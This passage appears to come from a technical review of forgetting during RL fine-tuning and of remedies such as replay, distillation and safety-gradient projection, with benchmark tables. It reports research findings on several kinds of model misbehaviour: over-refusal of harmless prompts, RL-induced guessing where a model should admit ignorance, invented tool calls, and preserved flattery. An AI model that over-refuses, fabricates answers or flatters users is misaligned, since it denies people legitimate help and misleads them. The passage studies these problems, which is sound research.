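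Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a repair of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents, and the model became worse at following instructions. They tried mixing in chat responses that the original model had written, but no proportion fully preserved the model's IFEval score. LoRA didn't preserve it either, and the model learned less. They then took a model trained on 70% documents and 30% chat data and distilled the original Qwen3-8B into it, using general chat prompts.

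| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The repair recovered four of the last six points on IFEval, and the remaining two are only about 11 prompts. The document score also rose, although the repair used no documents, so the model must already have stored some facts that it hadn't been able to use. But replay accounts for 34 of the 38 IFEval points between the second and last rows, and Thinking Machines reports no attempt to repair the model trained on documents alone. The experiment therefore supports using replay and repair together, but provides little evidence on whether repair could replace replay. The damage also came from supervised training, not RL.

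A repair needs far fewer steps than the original RL because the teacher scores every token. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths by RL for 70 steps, then used the trained model as the teacher and distilled it into the original base model. The base model reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps.

Ordinary SFT on the old model's responses might work as well as on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines found that training Qwen3-32B on its own responses lowered its IFEval score at any practical learning rate. Xie and colleagues, however, found that carefully tuned SFT recovered almost as much of the specialists' gain as on-policy distillation. In their main setup with the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours of training and SFT took 26, not counting the time spent once on generating the specialists' responses. On-policy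 distillation protected other abilities slightly better, by 1.1 points on average. When a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned agentic tasks from 8-billion-parameter specialists, other abilities fell by 14.8 points with SFT but only 3.3 with on-policy distillation. However, on-policy distillation recovered only 73% of the specialists' gain in that setup, while SFT recovered 99%.

### Replay that left little to repair

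*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a supervised run in which replay appears to have been enough. The run trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, to use a computer terminal, write Welsh and follow British cultural norms. Replay made up about 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens collected, because the terminal examples were very long. It consisted of the original model's new responses to chat prompts, its reasoning traces, and examples from its published post-training data.

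With reasoning switched on, the IFEval score was 90.2% both before and after training. GSM8K went from 93.6% to 94.0%, and IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, rose from 69.7% to 73.8%. The model also learned the new material, solving 29 of 55 terminal tasks, up from 24, and scoring 61% on a 400-question Welsh test, up from 56%.

These results only compare the finished model with the original, so they can't show how much replay contributed. The run lasted one epoch and used LoRA with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ or lower, which might have limited forgetting even without replay. The tests also cover little beyond maths and instruction following, and the replay data trained instruction following directly.

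### Earlier checkpoints and specialists as teachers

Several developers now finish RL with distillation. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final distillation stage meant to recover skills that declined during successive rounds of RL. The last checkpoint of each earlier stage served as a teacher on prompts from that stage's training set. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that distillation recovered benchmark scores that had dropped during specialised stages. These are the closest examples of repair after RL. They show that large developers find it useful, but neither paper compares it with an auxiliary objective during RL.

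*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained specialists by RL from a shared SFT model with 309 billion parameters, then distilled them into a student. For some abilities, no specialist beat the student's starting point, so the developers used an unchanged copy of that starting point as the teacher. By default, they also added an ordinary reward to the distillation advantage, which should reduce the risk of losing what the reward measures.

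| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7 | Itself | 84.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | Itself | 84.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.2 | Itself | 22.1 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | Itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | Itself | 86.2 |

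The five rows marked "Itself" test preservation. Four of those scores rose or barely changed, but creative writing fell by 3.9 points even though the original model was available as a teacher. Distillation can also cause forgetting when a model learns from its teachers one after another. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a distillation stage on code lowered one logic benchmark from 43.2 to 30.6. Adding replay that kept the model close to its previous version raised the average score, so a long repair may need an auxiliary objective too.

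DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialists into one model and says in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that this avoids the decline in performance that merging and mixed RL often cause. The comparison by Xie and colleagues supports the claim about merging, at least for small models, but joint RL did slightly better than distillation in their tests. Large developers may still prefer separate specialists because one team can change its domain's training without retuning everyone else's.

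### Data, compute and access to earlier models

| Remedy | Data for old abilities | Earlier models | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text loss during RL | Pretraining or curated text | None | Doubled InstructGPT's RL training time |
| Extra rewarded tasks | Prompts and reliable scores | None | More responses to generate and score |
| Averaging with the old model | Tests only | The model before RL | Minutes, plus testing |
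| Merging specialists | Tests only | The starting model and every specialist | One RL run per specialist |
| Distillation afterwards | Prompts only | A teacher for each ability | New responses, scored by the teacher |

Averaging and distillation suit teams that fine-tune someone else's open model, because they have the original weights but rarely the pretraining data. Distillation also works for abilities that are hard to score, such as translation.

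Keeping many large teachers available takes a lot of memory. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. At two bytes per parameter, they take up about 6 terabytes, so the developers had to keep them in ordinary memory and move one at a time onto the GPUs. Merging needs the specialists only once. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) improves on simple merging by having each specialist answer a few hundred problems, then solving layer by layer for the weights that best reproduce every specialist's output. This method requires no gradient training, but it does require problems for each ability.

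Averaging with the old model's weights is the easiest of these remedies to add to a controlled experiment. Developers already have both sets of weights from the plain RL runs, so they only have to test a few values of $\alpha$ and compare the results with the runs that used the auxiliary objective, at the same main-task score. If the averaged models retain as much of the old abilities, the auxiliary objective isn't worth the extra computation in training.

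## Can auxiliary objectives protect honesty and safety?

A reward for correct maths answers doesn't measure whether a model admits when it doesn't know something or refuses to help with a crime. RL can therefore erode honesty and safety, just as it can erode translation. Safety training can also weaken a model's reasoning. Researchers have tried auxiliary tasks and related methods to address both problems.

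### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On UMWP, a test of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this reply to 30% of the problems before RL and 8% after. All four models gave it less often after RL on all three tests of this kind, and most ended close to zero.

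The reward explains the decline. On a solvable problem, a correct answer receives 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, so the model learns to guess.

To counter this, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite training problems so that they had no answer. It could delete a key fact or make it vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. In one original problem, a number is erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the model must work out which one from the average of the rest. The rewrite leaves out the starting number, so many lists fit. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of the rewrites correct.

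On the rewritten problems, only "I don't know" earns a reward of 1. The table compares ordinary RL with a run in which these problems replaced 10% of the training data. The middle columns show how often the models said "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the last column shows the average change across five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Maths (UMWP) | Factual questions (SelfAware) | Change in maths accuracy (points) |
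|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | −2.2 |

This is an auxiliary rewarded task with its own prompts, scoring rule and set share of the training data, and it covers a behaviour that the main reward ignores. It improved that behaviour rather than just preserving it, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended far above its original 30%.

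The models still attempted maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 85% of GSM8K's school problems, down from 90%. The factual results are harder to interpret because Song and colleagues tested no factual questions that had answers. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would also have scored 100% on SelfAware.

Some loss of accuracy is built into this reward. Suppose a share $u$ of the problems has no answer and the model can't tell which ones. Saying "I don't know" then earns $u$ on average, while trying a problem earns $(1-u)c$, where $c$ is the chance of solving it if it is solvable. Giving up pays more whenever

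$$c < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

With 10% unanswerable problems, the model should give up on any problem it would solve less than 11% of the time. With 50%, it should always give up unless it can tell which problems are unanswerable. Accuracy did fall further at higher shares. At 50%, average maths accuracy was about 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 55% without the unanswerable problems, and 25% for Llama, compared with 36%. A share of 1% barely improved honesty. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed a share of 30% to improve, probably because it said "I don't know" so rarely that RL had almost nothing to reinforce.

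Developers can also change the main reward. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$. Answering then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the time. Unlike the reward used by Song and colleagues, this makes it worthwhile to admit ignorance on a hard problem that does have an answer. But the right penalty changes as the model improves. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct began with about 70% accuracy on the GSM8K training problems it answered. With $\lambda$ at about 3, the threshold was 75%, and the model passed it within 40 steps and kept answering. With $\lambda$ at about 9, the threshold was 90%, but accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in two runs, so "I don't know" still had the higher expected reward.

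Unanswerable maths problems may not deal with every kind of dishonesty that comes with reasoning training. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that even training on maths made models invent more tool calls, and its ablations linked this to reasoning itself more than to RL. The 2026 version adds that prompting and DPO reduced the invented calls only by making the models less useful.

### Does maths training make models less safe?

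RL on maths seems to do less damage to safety than to honesty. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after RL on maths or code. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.02 after RL, but rose by 0.83 in two models trained by SFT on worked solutions. They conclude that RL with verifiable rewards maintains safety.

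That average combines models that differed widely in safety before training. On the largest set of prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers 62.6% of the time before RL and 52.6% or 38.0% after it, depending on the algorithm. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the safest model at the start, went from 9.9% to 15.7% after RL. That increase is about four standard errors, although the rate hardly changed on the four smaller sets. The two SFT models, which started from the same model, reached 27.5% and 50.3%. RL was much safer than SFT, but the evidence doesn't show that it preserves a well-aligned model's safety.

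### Safety training that weakens reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case by fine-tuning s1.1-32B, one of those two SFT models, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. Every response in the DirectRefusal dataset was a refusal after the same short piece of reasoning, while the SafeChain dataset contained long reasoning. The first score averages three tests of maths and science.

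| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less, but it also improved safety much less. Both used SFT for five epochs at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, which caused severe forgetting in the imitation experiments described earlier. The results therefore don't show how much reasoning ability the model would lose with RL or gentler settings.

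A low rate of harmful answers can also hide a tendency to refuse harmless prompts. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B, trained with DirectRefusal, refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to look dangerous. A safety reward may also fail to measure whether a model is willing to answer such prompts.

### Projecting updates away from general abilities

Instead of adding a loss on general tasks, developers can restrict the updates that safety training is allowed to make. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, did this with a method they call NSPO. A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $k$ into an output $Wk$. If training changes the matrix by $\Delta$, the output changes by $\Delta k$, so a change with $\Delta k = 0$ leaves that output alone. NSPO finds such changes in four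 steps:

1. Before training, run 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code through the original model. For each weight matrix, collect the input vectors as the columns of a matrix $K$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$. Each eigenvalue shows how strongly the general examples use that direction.
3. Keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005, as the columns of $\hat U$. The general examples hardly use these directions.
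4. At every GRPO step, compute the safety gradient $G$, replace it with $G\hat U\hat U^\top$, and update the weights.

Suppose one row of $W$ receives the input $(0.6, 0.8)$ on every general example and $(1, 0)$ on a harmful prompt, and the safety gradient for that row is $(1, 0)$. A step of size 1 would change the output by 1 on the harmful prompt and by 0.6 on the general examples. The direction perpendicular to the general input is $(0.8, -0.6)$, and projecting the gradient onto it gives $(0.64, -0.48)$. A step equal to the projected gradient changes the output by 0.64 on the harmful prompt and by $0.64 \times 0.6 - 0.48 \times 0.8 = 0$ on the general examples.

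If every layer gives the same outputs on the general examples, the next layer receives the same inputs, so the model's final answers stay the same. In practice they change slightly, because the eigenvalues are small rather than zero. Adam's rescaling can also weaken the protection, as it can with gradient surgery. The guarantee covers only text that resembles the 1,000 examples.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO reduced the rate of harmful answers from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench. None of the model's seven general capability scores fell by more than 0.1 points. Llama3-8B-Instruct also became safer, but lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval. These are very good results for a method that adds less than 10% to the time per training step, though the tests didn't include harmless prompts that look dangerous.

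### Safety tasks in larger mixtures

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a projection with auxiliary tasks. After a short SFT stage, they used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters on harmful requests, maths, programming and general questions. When the safety and reasoning gradients conflicted, the training code corrected only the safety gradient, whereas PCGrad corrects both. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, where StrongReject measures the safety of responses to harmful requests.

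| Training | StrongReject | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 50.2 | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| Full method | 99.6 | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| Without projection | 98.9 | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Without reasoning tasks | 98.3 | 90.6 | 30.1 |

The programming score fell by six points, although according to the abstract the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The scores suggest that the test has 166 problems, so the drop is ten problems and could partly be chance. With the projection, the model solved only two more problems on this test than without it. Averaged over five tests of reasoning and knowledge, the model lost 0.7 points, while the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models gained slightly.

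The researchers also added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and rewarded the model for answering them helpfully. Without these requests, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless test prompts, compared with 4.7% before safety training. With them, it refused 22.3%, and its average safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1. This auxiliary task prevented more than half of the new refusals with a small loss of safety, but the model still refused harmless requests much more often than before safety training.

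*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a 501-billion-parameter open model from the company Reflection. Safety tasks made up 5% of the RL mixture for one of the model's two teachers, with one harmless request for every five harmful ones. During RL, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5% (all changes here are relative). Distillation from both teachers then lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. Overall, refusal of harmful requests was about 3.5% higher than after SFT, and compliance with harmless ones was about 1.6% lower. Reflection reports no run without the safety tasks, so their effect on other abilities is unknown.

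There is less evidence for agents. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), SFT on agent-safety data raised Qwen3-4B's safety rate on one test from 44% to 91% but made the model less useful on ordinary tasks. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports that SFT followed by RL with safety feedback made Qwen3.5-4B safer while maintaining its usefulness. The two experiments used different data and models, so comparing them doesn't establish that RL was what preserved usefulness.

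### Does a smaller tax make models safer?

Developers can avoid an alignment tax by skipping the training that causes it, and users can avoid it by choosing another model. Few people would want safety training in a model meant for hard problems if it lowers reasoning accuracy by 31 points, as DirectRefusal did, but they have little reason to avoid it if the loss is less than a point. By this argument, methods that preserve ability also improve safety, because they make people more likely to adopt safety training. The argument seems strongest for open models, since anyone can fine-tune a version without the safeguards.

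The experiments above support only the first half of this argument. They show that developers can make the tax small on common benchmarks, but none measured whether a smaller tax changes what people train or use. Frequent refusals of harmless questions could put users off even if benchmark scores don't fall. The same techniques could also help someone who wants an unsafe model. NSPO's projection works with any reward, so a person training a model to comply with harmful requests could use it to preserve the model's maths ability.

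A more basic objection is that preserving everything also preserves what the training was meant to remove. In an early example, InstructGPT's text loss brought back some of GPT-3's misconceptions. Niu and colleagues found the same conflict in safety training, where GRPO without a KL penalty made models safe but damaged their general abilities. A penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ protected those abilities but severely weakened the safety gains, because it held the policy close to a model that still answered some harmful requests. NSPO has a milder version of this problem. Increasing the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 preserved ability better but made the models less safe, because it left fewer directions for safety training to use.

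The conflict is probably more serious when training cannot easily separate the unwanted behaviour from the rest. Requests for help with a crime look quite different from maths problems, so a model can learn to refuse them without changing how it does maths. Overconfidence is harder to separate because it affects ordinary answers. Only keeping Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct close to its original outputs would have left it trying to answer about 70% of the impossible problems in UMWP. Song and colleagues reduced that to 15% by rewarding "I don't know".

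Developers can reduce the conflict by being selective about what they preserve. CoKL keeps only answers that pass a check, and a rewarded task reinforces only behaviour that scores well. Neither approach reliably removes a fault that the developers haven't noticed. If the original model flatters people in ordinary conversation and developers use its replies as replay data, the auxiliary loss will preserve the flattery.
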